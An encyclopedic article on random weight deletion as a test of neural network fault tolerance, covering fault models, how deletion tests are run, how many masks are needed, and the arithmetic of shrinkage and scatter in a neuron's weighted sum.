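# Random weight deletion as a test of neural network robustness

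## Weights, faults and fault models

Random weight deletion tests how well a trained neural network tolerates damage. The tester sets a random fraction of the network's weights to zero, runs the damaged network on examples with known answers, and compares the results with those of the intact network. Researchers use the test mainly as a stand-in for hardware faults. Chips age and memory cells fail, and a network in a car or a spacecraft has to keep working when some of its stored numbers are wrong. The test has one setting, the deletion rate p, the probability that any given weight is set to zero, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about the chip. In the early 1990s, engineers were already questioning how well the test represents real hardware faults.

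### Neurons, layers and weights

A neural network consists of many copies of one small calculation. A neuron takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias b), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, and receives the inputs 2, 1 and 1. The total is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the output is 0.7. Deleting the weight −1.2 means setting it to zero, which raises the output to 1.9. The neuron still multiplies the second input by its weight, but the result is always zero, so that input no longer affects the output.

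A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs. Its weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. (Without the nonlinear function, two layers would collapse into one, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum.)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps until its outputs fit a body of examples. The weights then normally stay fixed, each stored in memory as a pattern of bits. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on defending AI chips against tampering, lists 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers as formats for them. The memory may be a separate chip or part of the processor. Faults can also affect the values that pass between neurons, so *FTT-NAS* (2020), which describes an automated search for fault-tolerant network designs, separates weight faults from "feature faults"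 in those values. Weight deletion imitates only weight faults.

### From fault to failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's internal state that is wrong, and a failure as the event in which the service the user receives departs from the correct one. For a neural network on a chip, the fault might be a worn-out memory cell, the error a weight that reads 0 instead of −1.2, and the failure a stop sign that the network classifies as a speed limit sign.

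The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at either step. A memory cell stuck at 0 does no harm while the bit it should hold is 0, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. An error may never reach the user, either because the system has some redundancy (they point out that it is hard to build one with none) or because nothing ever uses the wrong part of the state. In the neuron above, for example, losing the weight −1.2 does not change the output when the second input is 0.

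What counts as a failure depends partly on the definition. *FTT-NAS* counts a classifier as having failed only if its top choice differs from the intact network's. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, quote an older and often stricter criterion, on which a network tolerates a fault if its output stays within a distance ε of the original. If a classifier's probabilities for two classes shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, it has failed on the second criterion with ε at 0.1, but not on the first, because its top choice is unchanged. The chain from fault to failure also repeats at larger scales, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. A misread stop sign is a failure of the classifier but only a fault in the car, which may have a map or a second sensor to correct it.

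Random weight deletion starts in the middle of this chain. The tester writes the wrong value directly into the weights and watches for failures. People call this fault injection even though the tester neither breaks nor simulates any hardware.

### What a fault model leaves out

A fault model is a simplified rule for what goes wrong, where, how often and for how long, and it deliberately omits the physics. Simulating the chip down to its logic gates would be more detailed, but *FTT-NAS* rejects this as far too slow to repeat during training or a search over designs. A good fault model has to balance two competing requirements given in *Basic test concepts*, an online text on circuit testing: it must be simple enough to generate tests from efficiently, and representative enough that very few defective parts go undetected.

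The best-known fault model, the stuck-at model, comes from digital circuits, where every wire carries a 0 or a 1. It assumes that one wire keeps the same value whatever the circuit does. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at ten billion a second would take 58 years. The stuck-at model makes testing manageable because the tester only has to pick inputs that expose two possible faults per wire. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so feeding it two 1s reveals an output stuck at 0.

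Real defects are more complicated than the stuck-at model, but Patel (1998), in *Stuck-at fault*, argues that this criticism misses the point because abstraction is the model's main strength. Patel accepts calling the model abstract, logical or behavioural, but writes "don't call it a physical defect model". Slides by Patel (2005), *Stuck-At Fault*, add that a line "stuck at 0" need not be connected to ground.

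This defence only partly applies to neural networks. Circuit testers need inputs that separate good chips from bad ones, so a crude fault model is good enough if the inputs chosen with it also expose other defects. Deletion testing is harder because it is meant to estimate how much performance a damaged network loses, and that loss depends on which wrong value the weight takes.

The term "stuck-at-0" can change meaning when it is applied to networks instead of circuits. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024), a stuck-at fault holds one bit of a 32-bit weight permanently at 0 or 1. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015), "stuck-at-0" is another name for "loss of weight", in which the entire connection is gone, as in an open circuit. Only this second meaning matches weight deletion. A floating-point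 number has one sign bit, which is 1 for negative numbers. If that bit sticks at 0, a weight of −1.2 becomes +1.2 and a weight of 0.5 is unchanged, whereas deletion would set both to 0.

### Four choices in a weight-fault model

A fault model for weights must specify which weights are faulty, what values they take, how long the faults last, and whether the weights are chosen at random or by an adversary.

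Random deletion sets each weight to zero independently, with the same probability p. Some testers instead delete an exact share of the weights. Duddu and colleagues choose a percentage for each layer, generate a matching mask of zeros and ones, and multiply the weights by it. Rates from different fault models are not interchangeable. In *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of networks on small devices, the fault rate is the chance that a given stored value suffers one corrupted bit. In *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), it is the chance that any single bit flips. With 32-bit weights, a rate of 0.001 affects 0.1% of weights under the first definition and about 3% under the second.

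*From Arithmetic to Logic* assumes that bits fail independently, a strong assumption that it describes as a first-order abstraction, best suited to isolated memory upsets. Real hardware also produces clustered faults, for example when a word line (the wire that selects a row of memory) fails, and these can distort a whole layer more than independent faults would predict. Duddu and colleagues' physical explanation of their own fault model also involves clustering, since a single broken arithmetic unit or its memory knocks out several values at once, across several layers. This is a fair reason to test high deletion rates, but a weaker one for choosing the deleted weights at random.

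Deletion is defined by the value that replaces the weight, which need not be zero. *STAR* (2026), which covers hardware that stores weights as the conductance of tiny cells called memristors, by default sets half of the faulty weights to 0 and the other half to twice the layer's nominal maximum. Gaussian weight noise shifts every weight by a small random amount. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) distinguishes a constant form, w + ε, from a relative form, w(1 + ε), in which large weights move further than small ones. Sign reversal turns w into −w. A bit flip changes the weight to whatever number the altered bits encode.

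*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) makes the usual distinction between permanent and transient faults. Permanent faults come mostly from manufacturing defects and are modeled as stuck-at faults. Transient faults come from outside disturbances such as particle strikes or voltage problems, may last only briefly, and are modeled as random bit flips. The distinction is less sharp for weights. A particle strike is brief, but nothing rewrites a weight during normal use, so the wrong value stays. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) makes this point about driving software, where one flipped bit affects frame after frame of video. In a deletion test, the mask normally stays in place for a whole trial, so the fault is permanent for that trial.

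The last choice in a fault model is whether chance or an adversary selects the faults. Random faults produce a range of outcomes that a tester can average, while an adversary looks for the worst one. The attackers in *BARE-AI* search for the most sensitive weight bits, often with the same gradients used in training, and then flip them using methods such as Rowhammer, in which rapid repeated access to one row of memory disturbs the rows beside it. Duddu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks, and so does *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026). This exclusion matters because, if a network has one vital weight among a million, a random trial at p = 0.01 has a 1% chance of deleting it, while an attacker who can find it needs only one attempt.

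Some experiments choose which weights to delete but don't model an attacker. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, a 1989 conference paper on a simple network then popular in robot control, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci took what they called a "somewhat perverse outlook" and deleted the largest weights first to see how bad the errors could get. That network's output is a plain sum of the active weights, so losing a large one causes a large error. Pruning also sets chosen weights to zero, but it picks those judged unimportant, in order to make the network smaller.

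The table places random deletion beside its main rivals, each in its usual form.

| Fault model | Weights affected | Value they take | How long it lasts | Who picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | Each with probability p | 0 | The whole trial | Chance |
| Saturated weights | Each with probability p | The largest value the hardware can hold | Permanent | Chance |
| Gaussian weight noise | All | w plus a small random amount | One trial, or redrawn at each run | Chance |
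| Sign reversal | Each with probability p | −w | The whole trial | Chance |
| Random bit flips | Any weight with a flipped bit | The number the altered bits encode | Until something rewrites the weight | Chance |
| Stuck bits | Any weight stored in a faulty cell | w with one bit forced to 0 or 1 | Permanent | Chance |
| Bit-flip attack | A few sensitive weights | The number the altered bits encode | Until something rewrites the weight | Adversary |

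### Where the deletion model came from

Carter and colleagues complained in 1989 that people often called neural networks inherently fault tolerant on the basis of many anecdotes and surprisingly little rigorous work. Much of the confidence came from the brain, which keeps working as it loses neurons. Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, called the inference from brains to artificial networks "simply not true". When a multilayer perceptron, the standard layered network, was trained to approximate a mathematical function, losing one parameter could ruin what it had learned.

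Most of the early experiments disconnected links or removed whole units. This was a natural choice because a cut link resembles a lost synapse, corresponds to a broken wire, and is easy to program as a zero. Carter and colleagues were an early exception. They studied both "loss of weight" and a "saturated weight" fault, which might occur if the top bit of a stored weight stuck at 1.

Others soon objected that disconnection was too mild a fault. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found that a failed neuron can, at worst, disturb a network's output much more than the loss of its contribution would. Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets*, argued that disconnecting a link or unit represents an open circuit but not other hardware faults. Their fault model covered a variety of permanent stuck-at failures.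 To protect a network, they replicated its hidden units, the neurons between input and output, and combined the copies through the weighted sum in the next layer. They proved that complete protection against every possible single fault requires at least threefold redundancy.

Whether a network tolerates a fault can depend on the type of fault. Suppose a unit contributes +1 to a sum with no other terms, and the sign of the sum decides the answer. Now suppose the unit is split into two copies that contribute +½ each. If one copy fails and contributes 0, the sum is +½ and the answer is unchanged, but if it sticks at −½, the sum is 0 and no longer has a sign to decide the answer. With three copies of +⅓, one can stick at −⅓ and the sum is still positive.

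## How a random deletion test is run

A random deletion test repeats an ordinary accuracy measurement on damaged copies of one network:

1. Run the intact network on the test examples and record its answers.
2. Fix a deletion rate p.
3. Draw a mask M with one entry per weight. Each entry is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
4. Multiply each weight by its entry, W′ = W ⊙ M, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.
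5. Run the damaged network on the same examples, without retraining it, and record its accuracy.
6. Restore the original weights and repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh masks.
7. Raise p, repeat steps 3 to 6, and plot accuracy against p.

A similar loop works for other faults. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, force single bits of a weight to 0 or 1. They compare every faulty run, image by image, with the intact network's answers, which they call the "golden prediction". This catches changes that an accuracy score can miss, since a damaged network can lose some right answers, gain others and end up with the same accuracy. They also count a fault as unsafe if the network's confidence in its top answer moves by more than 5%, even if the answer stays the same.

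Retraining in step 5 would let the surviving weights compensate for the deleted ones, so the test would measure recovery instead of tolerance. Step 4 leaves the surviving weights unchanged for a similar reason. Dropout, a training method that turns off random neurons, normally scales up the output of the remaining neurons to keep the expected total constant. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) delete weights from language models and compare the resulting errors with those of people with brain damage. They skip the rescaling because they want to imitate an injury, and rescaling would amplify the surviving weights.

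### Choices that change the curve

The seven steps leave a good deal open, and two testers who both report "40% of weights deleted" may have done quite different things.

When each weight is deleted independently with probability p, the number of deleted weights varies from mask to mask. In a layer of N weights, it has a mean of Np and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). For a million weights at p = 0.4, that is 400,000 give or take 490, which makes no practical difference. But a small image classifier may have only 288 weights in its first layer (32 filters of nine weights each), and the share deleted from that layer varies by about 3 percentage points. Deleting an exact number of weights removes this variation. The function *torch.nn.utils.prune.random_unstructured* in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, deletes an exact number.

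The choice between deleting weights from one layer and from the whole network matters much more. The small digit classifier that Ruospo and colleagues tested has four layers, with 2,400, 51,200, 3,211,264 and 10,240 weights. Deleting 10% of the whole network removes about 328,000 weights, 98% of them from the third layer and only about 240 from the first. Deleting 10% of the first layer alone also removes 240 weights, or 0.007% of the network. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman first damaged all layers at once, then switched to one at a time because the layers differed so much in sensitivity.

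Single-layer tests are good for finding fragile parts, but they can miss failures that occur only when several layers are damaged. Roll and colleagues found clear symptoms when they damaged single layers of language models with about a billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms from damaging any one layer. When they damaged several layers together, deleting a quarter of the weights in one type of matrix caused repetitive loops in 41% of the responses.

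Testers also differ in what they count as a weight. Cheney and colleagues include the biases. Many modern networks also rescale a set of values to a standard size and then multiply each by a learned number, called a normalisation parameter. Setting one of these parameters to zero removes that value from the input of every neuron that uses it, so it does far more damage than deleting one ordinary connection. Roll and colleagues damage only the seven large weight matrices in each layer. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, include the normalisation parameters, though they add random noise to the chosen parameters instead of deleting them.

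A mask can last for the whole evaluation, which better imitates a permanent fault, or for a single input. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets the tester keep a weight fault for one image, one batch of images or a full pass through the test set. The expected accuracy is the same in each case, but the spread of scores differs. Suppose that half of all masks leave a network at 98% accuracy and the other half reduce it to 10%. A tester who keeps one mask for each evaluation gets scores of 98% or 10%, while a tester who draws a new mask for every image gets about 54% each time and can't tell from these scores that half of the damaged networks still reach 98%.

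As p rises, the tester can draw a new mask at each step or add deletions to the previous one. Adding deletions makes the masks nested, so a weight that is missing at 10% is still missing at 20%. A nested series follows one network as damage accumulates, and its curve is smoother because neighbouring points share most of their deletions. But if an early step deletes important weights, every later point tends to be low, so eight points from one nested run give less information than eight independent ones. *SPINE* (2026), a tool for injecting bit faults into networks with low-precision weights, accumulates faults in this way. The paper notes that a failure may then come from a combination of faults, which makes it impossible to estimate how often a single fault is critical.

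The last choice is whether to delete scattered connections or whole neurons. Deleting half the connections into every neuron removes as many weights as deleting all the connections into half the neurons, but Cheney and colleagues found that losing whole neurons did significantly more harm. This held in every layer they tested and at every rate from 10% to 90%, with one exception. One explanation they offer is that a neuron with half its inputs may still pass on a usable version of its signal, while a silenced neuron passes on nothing. Some studies of neurons report the number deleted instead of the rate. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), for example, gives results for 10, 100 and 1,000 randomly masked neurons, and 1,000 neurons are a larger share of a small model than of a big one.

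### Why deletion is popular, and what the convenience costs

Deletion is popular because the tester has little to specify. Each weight has only one possible deletion fault. For each bit fault, by contrast, Ruospo and colleagues have to specify a layer, a connection, a bit position and the value at which the bit sticks, which gives 64 possible faults per 32-bit weight and 153,600 in the 2,400-weight first layer of their digit classifier. Deletion also works the same way in every common number format, because all of them can represent zero, whereas switching from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers changes the list of possible bit faults.

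A deletion test can't show which bits are dangerous. In Ruospo and colleagues' experiments, every unsafe fault came from the exponent bits. Flipping an exponent bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one, which is why Gräfe and colleagues' tool has to check for infinite and undefined values. Deletion never produces such values, which makes the experiment simpler but leaves out the faults most likely to wreck the network.

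Having only one parameter also has advantages and drawbacks. Ruospo and colleagues object that tests with many simultaneous faults have a practically infinite number of fault patterns to choose from and no statistical rule for choosing, so the results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic and may not match real failure rates. Independent random deletion provides such a rule, and testers can sample from it properly, but it leaves out clustered faults.

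A random deletion test takes very little code. One call to PyTorch's function deletes a random share of a layer's weights and keeps the original weights and the mask alongside the damaged copy. PyTorch has a matching function for whole channels. Each call to the weight function draws only from weights that earlier calls have left in place, so two calls at 10% delete 19% of the original weights. A tester who adds up the percentages will therefore mislabel the horizontal axis of the results plot.

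To check whether the choice of zero mattered, Roll and colleagues instead replaced the deleted weights with the average weight of the matrix. The behaviour was very similar, which is unsurprising because the averages were tiny compared with the weights they replaced. They kept zero as the "most transparent" rule. The check covered only replacements close to zero, so it doesn't show what happens when a weight is stuck at a large value.

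Finally, p means the same thing in any network, which makes comparisons easy. In the master's thesis *Study and analysis of training strategies*, Cerón Viveros made weights in an 11-million-parameter image classifier read as zero and compared four optimizers, the algorithms that adjust weights during training. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent tolerated the faults best, followed by Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam. The thesis tested fault rates only up to 1%, so the ranking may not hold at 40%. Ruospo and colleagues argue that each network needs its own analysis, and that even updating a network's weights could change the outcome.

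### A small experiment with a large spread

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Manali Dangarikar and Cory Merkel trained small convolutional networks (three layers of 3×3 filters and a final layer of ten neurons) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Some networks also had adversarial training, which mixes in images with small pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. The researchers pruned some of the adversarially trained networks, removing the smallest 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the weights, and retrained them. Then they deleted random weights in steps and measured accuracy.

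The table gives their results for the adversarially trained networks as the mean and standard deviation of five runs. The attack is projected gradient descent, which searches for harmful pixel changes over many small steps.

| Pruned beforehand | No deletions | 40% deleted | 40% deleted, under attack | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 | 11.80 ± 0.39 |
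| 20% | 98.35 ± 0.12 | 80.89 ± 13.83 | 71.07 ± 10.55 | 12.20 ± 1.64 |
| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 81.07 ± 4.67 | 12.81 ± 2.01 |
| 60% | 98.39 ± 0.18 | 89.10 ± 7.02 | 78.95 ± 7.37 | 11.42 ± 0.13 |
| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 54.82 ± 17.83 | 12.54 ± 2.11 |

At 80% deletion, every network's accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. At 40%, the unpruned networks average 70.41%, with a standard deviation of 31.10 points. Four networks at about 84% and one at about 15% would produce those figures, and in that case none of the five would score close to the average.

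Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that the adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower deletion rates than the normally trained ones, and that the two curves separated noticeably beyond 20%. This agrees with an earlier finding they cite for fully connected networks. They suggest that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that becomes fragile as faults accumulate, an explanation they describe as consistent with the data but unproven. The adversarially trained networks also had five extra rounds of training, so the adversarial images may not be the whole cause.

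The other conclusion is that pruning made no clear difference. Accuracy at 40% deletion rises and then falls as pruning increases. With five runs in each group, the gap between 70.41% and 93.60% is only about 1.7 times its standard error, too little to rule out chance. The small spread in the 40%-pruned group is also weak evidence of a difference, because if each run has a one-in-five chance of collapsing, about a third of five-run experiments will contain no collapse. The data are too noisy to show whether pruning affects fault tolerance.

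The deletion rates are uncertain. Dangarikar and Merkel write that each step set "10% of the remaining active weights" to zero, up to 80% in total. Taken literally, this leaves 0.9ᵏ of the weights after k steps, so eight steps would delete 57%, and reaching 80% would take 15 or 16. If each step instead deleted 10% of the starting number, eight steps would delete 80%. It is unclear from the paper which they did. If they took eight literal steps and labelled them 10% to 80%, the point marked 40% was really 34%, and the point marked 80%, where accuracy fell to chance, was really 57%.

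There is also a question about where the spread comes from. Dangarikar and Merkel attribute it to the particular pattern of deleted weights. But their five runs had "random initializations", meaning that each started training from different random weights and ended as a different network. If each run also had its own mask, then the network and the mask changed together, and five such runs can't separate the two. Separating them takes several masks on each of several networks. With m masks on each of k networks, the variance of the overall mean is

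σ²(network)/k + σ²(mask)/(km),

so extra masks shrink only the second term.

Other researchers have separated the two sources of spread differently. *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing* (2020) reports averages over 1,000 random perturbations of the same trained models, because training new ones took too long. All the spread therefore comes from the perturbations, and the results apply only to those models. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained 100 networks from different starting points and plotted the median and the middle half of the results, which summarize them better than a mean when some runs collapse and others are barely affected.

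### How many masks a mean needs

If the runs are independent, the uncertainty of their mean is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. For Dangarikar and Merkel's unpruned networks at 40% deletion, the standard error is 31.10/√5, or 13.9 points. The usual 95% interval for five runs is about 32% to 109%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the upper limit is a sign that the bell-curve assumption behind the interval fails here.

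Where the standard deviation is 31.10 points, reducing the standard error to 2 points takes (31.10/2)² runs, or about 240. A hundred runs would give a standard error of 3.1 points, and a thousand would give 1.0. With no deletions, the standard deviation is only 0.16, so one run is enough. It therefore makes sense to do a few runs at every deletion rate and the rest where the scores vary most, usually on the steep part of the curve.

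Most published tests use far fewer than 240 masks. Cheney and colleagues used three to five per point, while *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports means over 100 trials. Roll and colleagues drew a single mask for each combination of model, layer, matrix and rate, then looked for patterns across more than 2,500 such combinations. They also checked how much the choice of mask affected simple features of the output text, such as length and repetition. Damage to different types of matrix changed the output by 2.51 units on average, and using a different mask on the same matrix changed it by 2.42. A single mask is therefore poor evidence about any one layer, even if the average over many layers is sound.

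The sums are different if the tester wants to know how often a damaged network fails, because each mask then gives a yes or a no. To estimate a failure probability q to within a margin e, at 95% confidence, takes roughly

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q)/e²

masks. With q unknown, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives 384 masks for a 5-point margin and 9,604 for a 1-point margin. Ruospo and colleagues use a version of this formula for single bit faults and inject about 9,600 in each large layer. A collapse that strikes only one mask in thousands takes more masks still.

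When two networks are compared, the uncertainty of the difference combines the uncertainties of both means. With 240 masks each and the same wide spread, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. Gräfe and colleagues store each set of faults in a file so that testers can apply it again to a modified model. Reusing masks removes some of the random variation from the comparison if the two networks are versions of the same one, because each mask then damages both in similar ways. It helps much less for networks trained separately, because the same position in a matrix may hold an important weight in one and a useless weight in the other.

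Testers can often make time for all these masks by using fewer test images. At 70% accuracy, scoring 1,000 random images instead of MNIST's full 10,000 adds an error of only about 1.4 points and lets the tester run ten times as many masks in the same time. With the spread Dangarikar and Merkel found, 24 masks on the full set leave a standard error of 6.3 points, while 240 masks on the smaller set bring the total error down to about 2.5. Ruospo and colleagues went much further and tested their digit classifier on just 37 images.

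## What deleting weights does to a network's output

Randomly deleting weights makes a neuron's weighted sum smaller on average (shrinkage) and adds a random error that differs from mask to mask (scatter). Shrinkage depends only on the deletion rate, and many networks can tolerate it. Scatter depends on both the deletion rate and how many weights contribute substantially to the sum.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

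Ignore the bias and the nonlinear function for now, and write cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ for the contribution of input i to the sum s = Σwᵢxᵢ. Deletion keeps cᵢ with probability 1 − p and replaces it with 0 with probability p. The damaged contribution therefore has mean (1 − p)cᵢ and variance p(1 − p)cᵢ². Means always add up, and variances do too when the deletions are independent, so the damaged sum s′ has

mean = (1 − p)s

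variance = p(1 − p) Σwᵢ²xᵢ².

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, with 600 weights of +0.05 and 400 of −0.05. The intact sum is 30 − 20 = 10. Deleting each weight independently with probability p = 0.1 reduces the mean sum to 9.0. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = 0.225, so the standard deviation is 0.474, and about 95% of masks give a sum between 8.1 and 9.9. Deleting exactly 100 weights instead lowers the standard deviation only slightly, to 0.465.

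Deletion changes the weights proportionally much more than it changes the sum. A deleted weight changes by its full value, so the expected squared length of the change is pΣwᵢ², and the change is about √p times as long as the original weight vector. At p = 0.1, that is 32% of its length, while the sum typically moves by about 10%. The sum moves less because most of the change in the weights is scatter, which largely cancels when the terms are added. As a fraction of the original squared length, the expected squared change in the weights is p, with p² from shrinkage and p(1 − p) from scatter, so scatter accounts for 90% of it at p = 0.1. The expected squared error of the sum is 1 from shrinkage plus 0.225 from scatter, so scatter accounts for only 18%.

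### Why the number of contributors matters

Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

√((1 − p)/p) × |s|/√(Σcᵢ²).

The first factor depends only on the deletion rate. For the neuron with 1,000 inputs, the second factor is 10/√2.5, or 6.3.

| Deletion rate | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.47 | 19.0 |
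| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.79 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

The sum varies most across masks at p = 0.5. Above that, its scatter falls because fewer weights remain, but its mean falls faster. The share of masks that make the sum negative therefore rises from only about 1.5% at p = 0.9 to about a fifth at p = 0.99.

The second factor depends on how many inputs share the sum and how much they cancel. A neuron with 200 weights of +0.05 also has a sum of 10, but at p = 0.1 its standard deviation is only 0.21. In the first example, the other 800 weights cancel in the intact sum, but deleting some of them still adds variation. A neuron that gets its whole sum from one weight of 10 has a 10% chance of losing all of it. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison between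 an output that averages n equal inputs and one that copies a single input. Both outputs lose a fraction p on average, but the variance of the averaging output is n times smaller.

The square of the second factor, s²/Σcᵢ², works as an effective number of contributors. It is 200 for 200 equal contributions and 1 for a single contribution. The neuron with 1,000 inputs has an effective number of only 40, so it is no steadier than a neuron with 40 equal contributions of 0.25.

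Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested a version of this idea on small networks that learned addition modulo 31, which works like adding hours on a 31-hour clock. Ordinary training produced a first layer with an effective count of about 154 out of 256 neurons. When the researchers made every neuron's training signal equally strong, the count rose to 254, and the network still added by the same method. They then deleted random neurons, without retraining, and averaged accuracy over deletion rates from 0 to 80%. This tolerance score was 0.674 for the ordinary network and 0.770 for the evenly spread one, although the evenly spread network was slightly less accurate when intact (97.6% against 99.8%). Another way of spreading the weights evenly, which left the training signal alone, gave the same tolerance, which suggests that the spread itself helps.

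The formula predicts the direction of this result but not its size. It treats the output as a sum of non-negative contributions, while the experiment involved deleting whole neurons from a nonlinear network and estimating the effective count from the size of their outgoing weights. The effective count is also a poor way to compare dissimilar networks. When Sager and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum, the network used its neurons less evenly than the one with equal training signals (81% effective use against 99%) but tolerated deletion slightly better (0.805 against 0.776). On another task, deciding whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1, an ordinary network had an effective count of 15% of its neurons and scored 0.865.

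### When shrinkage is harmless

If the input to ReLU, the function that turns negative totals into zero, shrinks by a tenth, so does its output. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinkage in every layer therefore multiplies all the final scores by the same number, and the top choice stays the same. Ten layers at p = 0.1 reduce the scores to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of their original size. This does change the network's confidence. If a classifier converts scores of 4 and 2 into probabilities with softmax, the usual method, the top class's probability falls from 88% to 67%. Under Ruospo and colleagues' test, that shift would count as a fault.

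The tester can also remove the shrinkage by dividing the surviving weights by 1 − p. This restores the mean of each sum but increases its standard deviation by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. For the neuron with 1,000 inputs at p = 0.9, the mean returns to 10 and the standard deviation rises from 0.47 to 4.7. Dividing reduces the expected squared error only if the effective number of contributors is greater than (2 − p)/(1 − p). With 40 effective contributors, it reduces the error up to p = 0.97 and increases it beyond that.

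Researchers who compress networks face the same trade-off. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes a method that keeps each connection with its own probability and divides the weights it keeps by that probability. Very small probabilities cause large random errors, so the researchers tried capping the multiplier at about 3.7. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) analyses DARE, a technique that takes the difference in weights between a fine-tuned language model and its base model, deletes each entry of that difference with probability p, and divides the rest by 1 − p. The bound on the output error is proportional to 1/√(1 − p), so raising p from 90% to 99% roughly triples the bound.

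A normalisation layer can remove shrinkage if it calculates its statistics from the current signal. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the average over a layer's neurons and divides by their standard deviation, so a common factor cancels. Batch normalisation usually doesn't remove shrinkage, because in normal use it divides by a standard deviation stored during training, which doesn't change when the signal weakens.

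Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, showed how much the outdated statistics can reduce accuracy. They removed the smallest 80% of the weights from ResNeXt-101, a large image classifier, and its accuracy fell below 4.1%. They then ran 6,400 training images through the pruned network and recalculated the stored means and variances. Accuracy rose to 78.9%, with no change to the surviving weights. The loss of variance compounds with depth. If each layer passes on 90% of the variance it should, only 7% remains after 25 layers.

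Saikumar and Varghese's figure of 90% was an illustration, but random deletion at p = 0.1 leaves exactly 90% of the original variance on average, if a neuron's inputs are independent and have zero mean. A shrunken copy of the signal makes up 81% of the original variance, and another 9% is scatter, which for a fixed mask is a distortion that varies from input to input. Recalculating the statistics restores the total to 100%, but a tenth of it is still distortion. Saikumar and Varghese also found that random pruning damaged a smaller network, MobileNet, far more than removing the smallest weights did, so their recovery figures probably don't apply to random deletion.

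Rescaling has limits even in pruned networks. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) describes rescaling each channel (the output of one filter) to restore part of the lost variance, so that later layers receive signals closer to their range before pruning. But according to *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026), this correction may amplify noise in a channel that has almost collapsed, because little useful signal remains.

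### When shrinkage does damage

Shrinkage does damage when it affects only some of the terms in a sum. The simplest case is a neuron with a bias, which stays the same when weights are deleted. If the neuron with 1,000 inputs has a bias of −9.5, its intact total is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, which ReLU passes on. At p = 0.1, the average total is 9.0 − 9.5 = −0.5, for which ReLU outputs zero. Only about one mask in seven leaves the neuron active. Dividing the surviving weights by 0.9 would bring the average total back to 0.5.

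Deleting biases at the same rate as weights doesn't keep them in proportion to the signal in a deep network. Each bias would shrink by a factor of 1 − p on average, but the signal that reaches the tenth layer has already shrunk nine times, and that layer's weights shrink it again. The biases there would have to shrink by a factor of (1 − p)¹⁰ to stay in proportion.

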